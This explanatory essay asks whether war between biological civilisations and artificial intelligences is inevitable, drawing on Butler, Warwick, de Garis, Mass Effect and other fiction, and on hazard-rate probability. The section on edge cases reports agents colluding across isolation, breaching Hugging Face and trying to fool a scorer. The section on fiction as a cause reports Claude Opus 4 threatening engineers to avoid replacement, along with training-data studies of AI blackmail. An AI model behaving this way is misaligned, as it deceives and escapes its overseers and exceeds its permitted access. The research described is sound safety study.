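# Is war between organic civilisations and synthetic intelligences inevitable over long periods?

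## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Some writers hold that no peace between a biological civilisation and the artificial minds it creates can last forever. They usually argue that if every year brings some chance of war, however small, war must eventually happen, even after a hundred thousand years of peace. Opponents reply that the chance can shrink over time, or that the two sides can come to need each other so much that neither has a reason to fight.

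The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants ever had, and that humans were building their own successors. He wrote that the machines' coming supremacy was "simply a question of time", and ended by calling for "war to the death" against every one of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill almost the whole human race. The Mass Effect video games later made a recurring war of this kind the centre of their plot. Outside fiction, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a takeover by machines was all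 but inevitable. He expected economic pressure to drive further automation and arms races to produce increasingly independent weapons. He thought that among machines able to modify themselves, those that acquired something like a will to survive would be the hardest to turn off.

Neither Butler nor Warwick quite makes the claim about war, though. In his letter, Butler argues that humans ought to start a war against the machines, and he expects a mild captivity if they don't. It is also doubtful how seriously he meant this. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a letter catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* he assured Charles Darwin that the novel's chapter on machines was only an exercise in defending an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity. Warwick, in an article for the *Times Higher Education*, told his readers to be ready for "a life of slavery,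 with human farms", which is subjection and would leave plenty of humans alive.

### The terms

An organic is a biological intelligent being, or a civilisation made up of such beings. Humans are the only known case. A synthetic is an artificial intelligence that can pursue its own goals and act on them in the world. A chess program is not a synthetic, because it acts only on the board. Nor were the machines that Butler wanted to destroy in 1863, so his war to the death would not have been a war between organics and synthetics.

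Two parties have a conflict of interest when they want incompatible things, whether or not they fight over them. War is large-scale, sustained violence between organised parties in pursuit of a goal. This definition closely follows *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* by Simon Goldstein. Violence covers killing or injuring members of either side, including synthetics, and destroying whatever keeps them alive or running.

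Much writing on the subject conflates conflict of interest with war. Proof that synthetics will want land, energy or freedom that organics are unwilling to give them would establish only a conflict of interest, and Goldstein points out that most conflicts of interest never end in war. The claim needs a further argument that this one would.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

On the strictest reading, war is logically necessary, so a history in which organics and synthetics lived together and never fought would contain a contradiction. Nobody has produced the contradiction, and one coherent story of lasting peace is enough to show that there is none. Butler himself supplied a coherent, though perhaps unappealing, story in which humans live on under the machines as horses and dogs live under humans, kindly treated and "probably better off" than in their wild state.

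A weaker reading makes war certain given unlimited time. If a fair coin is tossed forever, heads will turn up with probability one, even though an endless run of tails is logically possible. The argument from small chances needs this sense of inevitability, which doesn't imply that war will come soon or by any particular date. If the chance of war were one in a thousand in every century, forever, war would be certain in the long run, but the average wait would be about a hundred thousand years and the odds against war in the coming century would be 999 to 1.

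Another version of the claim forecasts that war is very likely within a stated time. Warwick's prediction has a date but is hedged. The Independent reported his view that a machine "life form" able to out-think humans could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. A forecast with a deadline can turn out false, which is a strength. It also requires more evidence, because its defender has to say how large the chance of war is, while the argument from unlimited time requires only that the chance never shrink towards zero.

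Finally, "inevitable" can mean a standing tendency that people can resist. Iron tends to rust in the rain, for example, but paint can protect it. Warwick seems to have meant something like this at least part of the time. According to its publisher, Warwick's book urges a treaty against the proliferation of intelligent machines, which would have little point if no treaty could prevent the outcome. Goldstein likewise refers to a "heightened chance" of war and proposes policies to reduce it.

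Writers slide between these meanings, often within a page. Warwick wrote in his article that it is "certain" that machines will become more and more intelligent. Two sentences later he presents slavery as if it were equally certain, although he has claimed certainty only for the growth in intelligence. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist then at Xiamen University in China, shifts more strikingly in his short paper *The Artilect War* (2008). He predicts a war over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly more capable than humans. In the abstract he writes that the war "will kill not millions but billions of people". Later he writes that the quarrel "may lead to" such a war, and soon after that the war is "likely". He uses "inevitable" only for the building of artilects, while setting out the case of the people who favour building them. A reader could come away from the paper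 believing in any of the last three senses.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the inevitability argument runs as follows.

1. Recurrence: organics keep creating synthetics, or keep meeting them.
2. Risk: every period in which the two coexist carries some chance of war.
3. Persistence: that chance does not fall towards zero fast enough to offset the passing of time.
4. Finality: one such war ends organic life.

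Persistence concerns the hazard, which is the chance that war breaks out in a given period if it has not broken out before. Recurrence, risk and persistence together imply that war is certain given unlimited time. The argument also needs finality to conclude that organics will be destroyed.

The recurrence premise is that periods in which war could break out keep coming. If a civilisation builds synthetics once, dismantles them and never builds another, or if an asteroid wipes it out early, it faces only a limited number of chances for war and may well avoid war in all of them. Warwick argues that people can't always switch machines off, because a country that switched off its military machines would be open to attack, and the Internet is already too big and too necessary for anyone to switch off. If he is right, organics who have synthetics will keep them.

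Risk supports the argument only if it means that war between the two parties really could break out in any year. Hardly anyone would put the chance of war at exactly zero, but some people may avoid saying zero only because they don't know whether war could break out. Repeating the chance over many years doesn't turn that uncertainty into confidence that war will come, just as someone who doesn't know whether a coin has a head on either side can't become sure of seeing heads by planning many tosses.

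The argument requires the hazard to persist, a condition that is easy to overlook because the phrase "however small" seems to cover it. If the hazard is 1 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the chance of war is never zero, yet the chances for all future centuries add up to no more than 2 per cent. Even a tiny hazard makes war certain eventually if it stays constant, while a much larger one may not if it shrinks quickly. A defender of the argument therefore needs some reason to think that time, experience and better institutions will not keep reducing the hazard.

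Finality seems to be the weakest of the four premises as it stands. Organics might win the war, settle after both sides are exhausted, or lose but survive, as they do in Warwick's farms. The premise can be repaired by claiming only that each war has some chance of ending organic life. If that chance is one in ten, organics have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten wars and about half a per cent chance of surviving fifty. But this version needs a stronger recurrence premise. Wars must keep happening even after organics have won one and have strong reason never to build a synthetic again.

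The meaning of "organics" is also a problem. Recurrence is most plausible if the word covers every biological civilisation there may be in the galaxy, because then somebody is always building synthetics somewhere. Finality is most plausible if the word means a single civilisation on a single planet, since a war that kills everyone on one world spares the others unless the victors go on to reach them. An argument that relies on the whole galaxy for its first premise and on one planet for its fourth uses the word in two different senses. It establishes at most that some civilisation will perish this way, which falls far short of showing that humans will.

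### Cases at the edge of the definition

All the premises concern war, so it matters which events count as one. The closest thing to a live test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, through a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the automated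 scorer worked, so they could fool it, than for the answers themselves.

That conclusion about motive deserves some caution. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records, and they were not confident they would have caught it lying. The misalignment itself is not in dispute, since OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

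The incident meets much of the definition, but it lacked violence. The agents had a goal that OpenAI had not given them and did not want them to have, and they acted on it outside the test, which is enough to make them synthetics of a limited sort. They were also an organised party. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, and others risking failure at their own tasks to gather information for the group. They had no government, but Goldstein argues that a swarm of agents acting in concert can wage war without one. The intruders gained access to some internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but none of these accounts mentions a death, an injury or a wrecked machine. The incident was a conflict of interest that led to what would have been a crime if people had done it, rather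 than a war or a small part of one.

Cotra, one of the investigators, still finds the incident alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. She may be right, but that wouldn't make the incident a war, since her judgement is about how quickly the agents' abilities and motives are becoming more dangerous. The incident does bear on the risk premise, because it is now much harder than before July 2026 to doubt that separate AI systems would ever combine into anything large enough to be a party to a war.

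A war between two states that both use AI weapons does not count as a war between organics and synthetics, however many people it kills. The parties are organic and the goals are theirs, and the weapons are instruments even when they choose their own targets. The war would count if the weapons kept fighting after both governments had agreed to stop, for ends that neither government had set. Wars between states could well make that more likely, because a government at war would be reluctant to switch off its machines. Such wars are therefore possible causes of a war with synthetics, but counting them as instances of one would inflate the record with ordinary human wars. A war would still be between organics and synthetics if some synthetics fought alongside humans against others that had organised for their own purposes.

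De Garis's war, though often cited in this debate, also fails the test, because it is fought between humans over whether synthetics should exist. His two main camps are the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and the Terrans, who fear that artilects would come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. In his account, the Terrans strike first, before there are any artilects to defend the Cosmists, who have anticipated the attack and strike back. His evidence is also thin. He gets the figure of billions of dead by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). At best, this suggests how deadly a great war would be late in this century, but it doesn't show how probable one is. He adds that his lecture audiences split about evenly on whether to build artilects, but people split evenly on many questions without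 killing each other over them. A Terran victory would also count against the inevitability argument, because it would end the recurrence on which the argument relies.

De Garis also imagines a third camp, the Cyborgs, who turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their own brains. A woman with a processor in her skull is still organic, but after enough additions she could not be clearly classed as either organic or synthetic. A civilisation of such people could hardly fight a war between organics and synthetics, because they would no longer be two distinct groups.

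The remaining case is slow displacement, in which synthetics take over the work, the decisions and eventually the resources. In 1863 Butler thought this had already begun, with more people every day "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. Because there is no violence, this is not war, but it could still leave organics powerless or gone. Either of the argument's two conclusions could therefore be true without the other, since organics could survive a war or disappear without one. Butler expected the machines to be kind, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. He admitted that they would need humans to build them only until they could reproduce by themselves.

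## The claim in science fiction, and what stories can show

The Mass Effect games contain the most explicit version of the inevitability argument in popular fiction, along with most of the objections to it. Near the end of *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the player's character, Commander Shepard, meets the Catalyst, an artificial intelligence that controls a fleet of giant machines called the Reapers. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the Reapers lie dormant between the galaxies for fifty thousand years at a time. When they wake, they harvest every civilisation advanced enough to travel between the stars and leave younger species to develop until the next visit. The Catalyst's reason, as the games site Giant Bomb summarises it, is that synthetics will always rebel against the organics who made them. It sends the Reapers to clear away advanced civilisations before a synthetic uprising can wipe out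 all organic life.

The Catalyst takes "organics" to mean every living people in the galaxy, including those that have not yet discovered fire. Its argument therefore avoids the shift between one planet and the whole galaxy that weakens the ordinary version, but it needs a much stronger claim about how final the war would be. A war that destroyed one civilisation would not justify the harvest, which itself destroys civilisations. The victorious machines would have to go on to wipe out every other people in the galaxy permanently.

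### The evidence inside the story

The oldest evidence for the Catalyst's premise concerns the Leviathans, an organic species that ruled the galaxy long before humans existed. The peoples they ruled kept building synthetics that destroyed them, so the Leviathans built the Catalyst to solve the problem. In the Extended Cut, an update that the developer, BioWare, released after players protested against the ending, Shepard can learn that the Catalyst began as an arbitrator between organics and synthetics. It turned to harvesting only when diplomacy failed, and it made the first Reaper out of its creators.

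Javik, the last survivor of the Protheans, describes a more recent case. His people dominated the galaxy in the cycle before ours, and he tells Shepard that they met machine intelligences early in their history and that the machines rebelled. The Protheans responded by forcing every other organic species into a single empire. They also fought the zha'til, a people whose implanted artificial intelligences had taken them over. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the Protheans destroyed the zha'til by making their home star explode.

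All this supports the idea that such wars are common. It gives much less support to finality, because Javik also says that the Protheans were turning the tide against the machines when the Reapers arrived, and organics seemed close to winning. The Protheans also conquered any species that refused to join them, so their wars with machines may be better evidence of how empires behave than of how synthetics do.

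The clearest example of a synthetic that turned on its makers may be the Catalyst itself. The Leviathans had told it to preserve life, and it carried out the order in a way they would never have accepted, though nobody had oppressed it and it wasn't seeking freedom. This is a failure of alignment, which is the degree to which a synthetic's goals include the good of organics. Such a failure requires no hatred on either side. The example shows how one machine with a badly chosen goal could destroy its makers, but it doesn't show that every machine would.

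The geth are the main evidence on the other side. The quarians built them as cheap labour about three centuries before the first game. When the networked geth began to ask about their own existence, the quarians panicked and tried to shut them all down. The geth fought back and drove the quarians into exile. In *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, Shamus Young (2016) points out that the geth then left everyone else alone for hundreds of years and turned hostile only under the influence of the Reapers. He concludes that the Reapers are "the only apparent cause" of the problem they are supposed to solve.

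He also cites EDI, the artificial intelligence aboard Shepard's ship. A ruthless human organisation built her from Reaper technology and restricted what she could do, yet once the crew lifts the restrictions she repeatedly risks her life for them. Her history is more violent than he suggests. The third game reveals that she grew out of a military program that killed soldiers in the first game. Still, she stays loyal when she could easily do otherwise.

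Shamus Young allows that the geth might be an exception, but objects that the ending then requires players to ignore everything the games have shown them. This is a fair criticism of the story, but it doesn't refute the premise, because examples of friendly machines don't disprove a claim about the very long run.

Players can also make peace between the quarians and the geth, but only if they made certain decisions in the earlier games. In Input's *'Mass Effect 3' works better as propaganda than an RPG*, a critic notes that anyone who starts with the third game must let one people exterminate the other. The critic finds that version both more consistent and repellent. On this reading, the game's message is that different kinds of beings cannot share a galaxy, and that the only alternatives are slaughter, slavery and merging everyone into one kind. The critic doubts that BioWare intended this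 message.

Whatever BioWare intended, the two versions bear on the persistence premise. The quarians are organic and the geth synthetic in both, but the war ends in extermination or in peace depending on what Shepard did in the preceding years. If the hazard depends that much on conduct, nobody can work it out just from knowing that one party is organic and the other synthetic.

The peace between the geth and the quarians is a weak counterexample. It is very new when Shepard reaches the Catalyst, and both peoples face an enemy that means to destroy them. The Catalyst could reply that the peace won't last, and nothing in the game proves otherwise. The geth's three quiet centuries are better evidence, though they amount to less than 1 per cent of a cycle.

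Athena, who writes the blog AmbiGaming Corner, defends the Catalyst by arguing that literature is full of creations that overtake their creators. Her examples include the Olympian gods, who overthrow the Titans; Frankenstein's creature, who ruins the man who made him; and Snow White, who surpasses her stepmother in beauty. But Snow White surpasses her stepmother without starting a war, and children replace their parents in every generation, usually without killing them. These examples support the Catalyst only if "rebel" can mean "surpass", but it has to mean "exterminate" for the harvest to make sense. Athena seems to recognise this, since she tells a reader that "overcoming" would be the better word and that she does not believe creators and creations must destroy one another.

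A reader of Shamus Young's essay offers a better defence. He argues that some short-sighted group will eventually build an artificial intelligence that is meant to be violent and give it the tools to mine its own resources and build its own machines. One such machine would be enough to start a war, even if synthetics in general were not hostile. Peaceful synthetics might have as much reason as organics to stop it, however, and the two could well end up fighting on the same side.

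### What the harvest hides

The Catalyst at least has a lot of experience. Giant Bomb places the Leviathans billions of years in the past, and one harvest every 50,000 years makes 20,000 harvests in a billion years, enough that a human historian with as many cases would be worth listening to.

Each harvest stops the record just when the Catalyst most needs it to continue. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that the observer knows what happened in each case up to a certain date but not what would have happened afterwards. A medical trial that ends after five years, for example, cannot show how many patients would be alive after fifty. The Catalyst's evidence has a worse problem, because the harvest that ends each observation also destroys the civilisation being observed.

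Suppose that in every cycle organics live alongside synthetics for 500 years before the Reapers come, and that the chance of war in each of those years is 0.2 per cent. About 63 per cent of cycles would then see a war before the harvest. The yearly chance might stay at 0.2 per cent forever, in which case every civilisation would eventually go to war if the Reapers left it alone. But the same record would result if the chance dropped to zero after 500 years of living together, and then more than a third of civilisations would stay at peace for good. Another 20,000 harvests would measure the 63 per cent more precisely, but the Catalyst still could not tell which of these was true.

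The cycles are not independent trials either. Sovereign, a Reaper that Shepard fights in the first game, explains that the Reapers leave their technology behind so that each new civilisation will develop along the paths they want. That technology may itself make war with synthetics more likely, so the outcomes of twenty thousand civilisations that all built on it are weak evidence about a civilisation that developed its own.

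Even if organics and machines had always gone to war, that would not show that one of these wars would eventually have ended all organic life. A reader of AmbiGaming Corner points out that no war in the story has done so. Machines have destroyed their own makers, but other organic species have always survived. Humans could hardly collect data on their own extinction, but the Catalyst is a machine and could have watched the last organic die, yet it has no such case to report.

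The Catalyst might answer that it cannot wait for the missing evidence, because the extinction of all organic life would be permanent. People are often right to take precautions against disasters that have never happened. But this precaution, the harvest, is itself a war of synthetics against organics, repeated every 50,000 years. To justify it, the Catalyst would have to know that the wars it prevents would be worse, and it never lets those wars run their course. It could instead have taken the milder precaution of leaving one cycle alone and keeping the Reapers ready in case any machines began to spread.

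The choices the Catalyst offers Shepard rest on its assumption. Shepard can destroy all synthetic life, take control of the Reapers, or merge organics and synthetics into one kind of being, and none of these is a plan for the two to live side by side. In the Extended Cut, Shepard can refuse all three. The Reapers then win, but the next cycle finds peace with the help of records left by one of Shepard's companions.

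### How other stories arrive at war or peace

In the 2004 remake of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the war comes from a grievance. Humans build the Cylons as workers and soldiers, the Cylons rebel, and an armistice then holds for forty years. Each year the humans send an officer to a station for talks, but the Cylons send nobody. When the Cylons return, they destroy the twelve human worlds in a nuclear attack. The characters repeat a line of scripture saying that all this has happened before and will happen again, which is the recurrence premise. Yet some Cylons change sides, and in the end survivors from both sides settle on Earth together.

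In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, the machines attack without a grievance. Two species fought a war in the distant past, and one of them built self-reproducing machines with orders to destroy all life. Both species are long dead, but the machines are still carrying out those orders. This is an extreme version of the weapon that keeps fighting after its government has gone. It is the best support in fiction for finality, because machines that can copy themselves and cross the galaxy would not stop at one planet. It also requires very little recurrence, since building one such weapon once would be enough.

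In Gregory Benford's Galactic Center novels (1977 to 1995), the war comes from competition for places to live. In *Great Sky River* (1987), machines have made a planet colder and drier to suit themselves. The few remaining humans, whom the machines mostly treat as vermin, survive by scavenging and running. The machines' need for the planet is the weak point in this explanation, because beings that do well in cold and dryness, and can build in open space, have less reason than most to fight over a world with air and water.

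Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set about ten thousand years after a war called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that probably alludes to Samuel Butler's call for war on the machines. Later novels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson describe a revolt against a ruling machine mind. In *Dune*, however, an old teacher explains that people turned their thinking over to machines, which allowed other people with machines to enslave them. That sounds more like a war among humans over the use of machines. The victors forbade anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and the ban still holds thousands of years later. In Herbert's history, then, organics survive the war and prevent a recurrence, which contradicts two of the argument's four premises.

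These wars have different causes. Better treatment might have prevented the Cylons' revolt, but it would not stop a Berserker or help people who are really controlled by other people. Someone who cites all four as signs that war is inevitable is combining different risks, each of which needs its own evidence.

The best-known fictional peace between humans and machines is in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). In them, humans have shared a civilisation for thousands of years with the Minds, machines vastly more intelligent than they are. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks attributed this peace to the Culture's abundance, which means nobody needs to exploit anybody, and to its acceptance of machines as citizens. Its artificial intelligences are also created with certain broad traits, including a desire to live and to understand things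 and a capacity to enjoy their existence. Banks argued that people in space would be hard to dominate, because their ships and habitats would have to be nearly self-sufficient and could leave.

The Culture fights a terrible war against a species called the Idirans, but its humans and its Minds fight on the same side. A sceptic would instead question whether builders can reliably produce minds with the right desires, and keep doing so when the builders are themselves Minds. Banks assumes they can and makes little attempt to show how. But if we grant the assumption, the peace between humans and Minds does not depend on luck from year to year.

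Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, first set out in "Runaround" (1942), forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, and after that require it to obey orders and protect itself. In many of his stories, the laws have unintended results. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy have quietly begun to push their opponents out of influential jobs, because they calculate that humanity would suffer without the machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin is delighted that "all conflicts are finally evitable", and adds that only the machines are now inevitable, which horrifies her listener. Humans have secured peace by losing control, which is roughly what Butler expected of the machines' rule.

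### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, objected to arguing from fiction. He complained that discussions of the subject tend to open with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films were historical cases. An author picks events to suit the story, so they are not a sample of what might happen. Yudkowsky also worried that people who know a film is invented may still start from its picture of the future and make small adjustments, when the evidence would never have led them to that picture.

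His complaint can be restated in terms of probability. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Čapek wrote his play, in which robots exterminate humanity, in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and he would presumably have written the same play whether or not such a war was coming. The same is true of almost every story about a robot war since. A thousand such stories are no better evidence than one, because none of the writers could know how things would turn out.

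Writers also favour conflict because a novel in which organics and synthetics get along for ten thousand years and nothing goes wrong would be dull. Even Banks set most of his stories at the edges of the Culture, where it deals with less contented societies. Asimov complained that science fiction kept retelling the story of the robot that destroys its creator, and he wrote his own robot stories partly in reaction.

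Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then at the University of Cambridge, examined 300 fiction and non-fiction works about intelligent machines for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then have no use for one another. They also hope for power over others but fear an uprising by the machines.

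Only the last of these fears resembles a war between organics and synthetics. The others are closer to the slow displacement that the definition of war excludes. Cave and Dihal classified themes, so their survey doesn't show how many stories end in war. The works they surveyed also came mainly from the English-speaking West. Even a complete count would not support the claim that war is inevitable, because it would measure the tastes of writers and their audiences.

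Stories can still serve some of the purposes of a thought experiment. They can show that a mechanism is coherent. Saberhagen's stories, for example, describe a war of extermination waged without anger, which challenges the belief that machines could be dangerous only if they came to hate people. Stories can also expose a premise that an abstract argument leaves out. "The Evitable Conflict" undermines the idea that organics who avoid war must be safe, and the Catalyst's harvest shows how much the argument depends on a future nobody has observed.

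A mechanism that works in a story may be impossible to build, because an author can skip the difficult steps. Saberhagen, for example, did not have to design a machine that could really repair and copy itself for millions of years. If the mechanism is possible, the story identifies one way a war might start, which gives the risk premise some support. But the story doesn't show how often such a war would start or whether the chance would shrink with time, which is what the persistence premise is about.

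### Fiction as a cause

Robot stories might also help to bring about what they describe, because language models learn from large collections of text that include fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding, published in The Atlantic, that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model are fiction. Only some of those can be about machines, but if a model learns from them how an artificial intelligence is supposed to behave, it may behave that way.

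In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers after learning that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes Claude, as saying that the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil.

The company's own researchers were more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chat and had not covered situations in which the model acts by itself with software tools. They think the model then falls back on what it absorbed from its original training text. They call science fiction the "most likely" source of its expectations about AI, but they did not test this, for example by removing science fiction from that text.

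The researchers did test the opposite treatment, using generated stories in which an artificial intelligence acts according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. That result does not separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced the rate of bad behaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3.

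Testing whether hostile text does harm requires models that differ only in the text about AI they were trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most of the text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human minds. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either badly or well. These documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also news articles, lectures and research papers.

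The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable answer and a harmful one. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to new situations. They also repeated the 2,671 questions after giving the models the kind of further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. For the last column, the researchers had told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

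| What the model read | Situations in the documents | New situations | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Ordinary writing about AI does seem to have made these models worse, since removing most of it lowered the rate of harmful answers. Adding more hostile material throughout training made little difference at first, and after assistant training the resulting model gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train away. A much smaller amount of hostile text in a short final stage did far more damage, which carried over to new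 situations and partly remained after assistant training.

These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the researchers removed news and technical writing on AI safety along with stories about evil computers. When they tested fiction on its own, they used only stories that show AI in a good light, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suspect that stories spend too many words on scenery and plot, or that models of this size cannot apply a lesson from a story to a dangerous decision. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with larger models and with stories that spelled out a character's reasons, but nobody has tried the same stories in both settings. The test is also crude, because choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a plan.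 Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each model more than once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

A model can also pick up bad behaviour from stories with no machines in them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful character, who from then on gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training stories contained no such advice, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

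The researchers also found that the model was more likely to copy characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters each had a peculiar habit, another model, Kimi-K2.6, copied the helpful characters' habit in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about a tenth. A courteous human character who takes revenge may therefore be a worse influence on an AI assistant than a murderous robot. If so, developers could not solve the problem by removing stories about robots from the training data, because stories about human revenge, one of the oldest subjects in literature, would remain.

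In all these experiments, researchers changed how often a model misbehaved by changing the text it learned from, and they could raise or lower the rate. Harmful advice about kitchen wiring, one of the cases tested, is very far from war, and future synthetics may not learn from text as today's models do. But any hazard that stories add depends partly on what organics choose to give the machines to learn from. Developers could keep reducing that hazard, or a careless one could raise it again with a few hundred pages of text.

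## Does a small chance of war become a certainty over time?

A constant hazard, however small, makes war certain in unlimited time, and the reason is easiest to see by working out the chance of peace. Let h be the hazard in each year. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one war within n years is therefore

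1 − (1 − h)^n

If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, the chance that war has broken out is about 10 per cent after ten years. It passes 50 per cent in the sixty-ninth year, and reaches about 63 per cent after a century and more than 99 per cent after 500 years. The figure for a century is below 100 per cent because adding up a hundred yearly chances of 1 per cent would count a history with two wars twice. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, puts the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at about 1 per cent a year.

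### When the hazard changes

If the hazard varies, the chance of peace through n years is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. Each hazard is the chance of war in that year given peace until then, so the formula holds even if what happens in one year affects the next. If every hazard is below one, war is certain in unlimited time if and only if the hazards add up to infinity.

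In a year with hazard h, the chance of peace is 1 − h, which is never greater than e^(−h). The chance of peace through n years is therefore at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards up to then. If S grows without limit, the chance of peace shrinks to zero. If S instead approaches a finite limit, then after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a later war cannot exceed their sum, so if peace lasts until that year, it has at least an even chance of lasting forever. The chance of reaching that year in peace is a product of finitely many nonzero numbers, so the chance of lasting peace is above zero.

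*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. It treats time as continuous, and survival is possible only if the area under the graph of the hazard over time is finite.

The physicist Richard Garwin gave an example in which the yearly chances of nuclear war have a finite sum. If the chance of war is 1 per cent this year, and each year's chance is 80 per cent of the last, the chances for this year and all later years add up to 5 per cent. The chance that war ever happens is slightly lower, about 4.9 per cent.

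Garwin's result depends on people continuing to make the same proportional progress. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, found that reducing the yearly hazard by a constant percentage keeps the eventual chance of war below 100 per cent, whatever the starting hazard, but not if the percentage itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent and falls by 20 per cent after the first year, 16 per cent after the second, 12.8 per cent after the third, and so on. The hazard eventually levels off at about 0.35 per cent a year, which makes war certain over time.

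War can also be certain if the hazard falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, so that it is 1 per cent divided by t in year t. These hazards add up to infinity, but so slowly that the chance of war is only about 13 per cent after a million years. It reaches one half after roughly 7 × 10²⁹ years, long after the last stars have burnt out.

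The risk of war might instead end abruptly. Suppose that each year organics and synthetics have a 1 per cent chance of going to war and a 3 per cent chance of entering a permanent peace, perhaps because they have merged or moved out of each other's reach. In most years neither happens, but when one does, it is three times as likely to be peace as war. The chance that war ever breaks out is therefore about 25 per cent.

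The table compares these cases, with the chance of war in per cent.

| Yearly hazard | Within 100 years | Within a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63 | over 99.99 | 100 |
| 1%, falling by a fifth every year | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1%, levelling off at 0.35% | 31 | over 99.99 | 100 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1 | 13 | 100 |
| 1%, with a 3% chance of permanent peace | 25 | 25 | 25 |

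Garwin's hazard and the one that shrinks as 1/t give almost the same chance of war in the first century, 4.9 and 5.1 per cent. Nobody could tell them apart from a hundred-year record, even though Garwin's makes war certain eventually and the other makes it unlikely ever to happen. Nobody could tell them apart from the Catalyst's interrupted record either.

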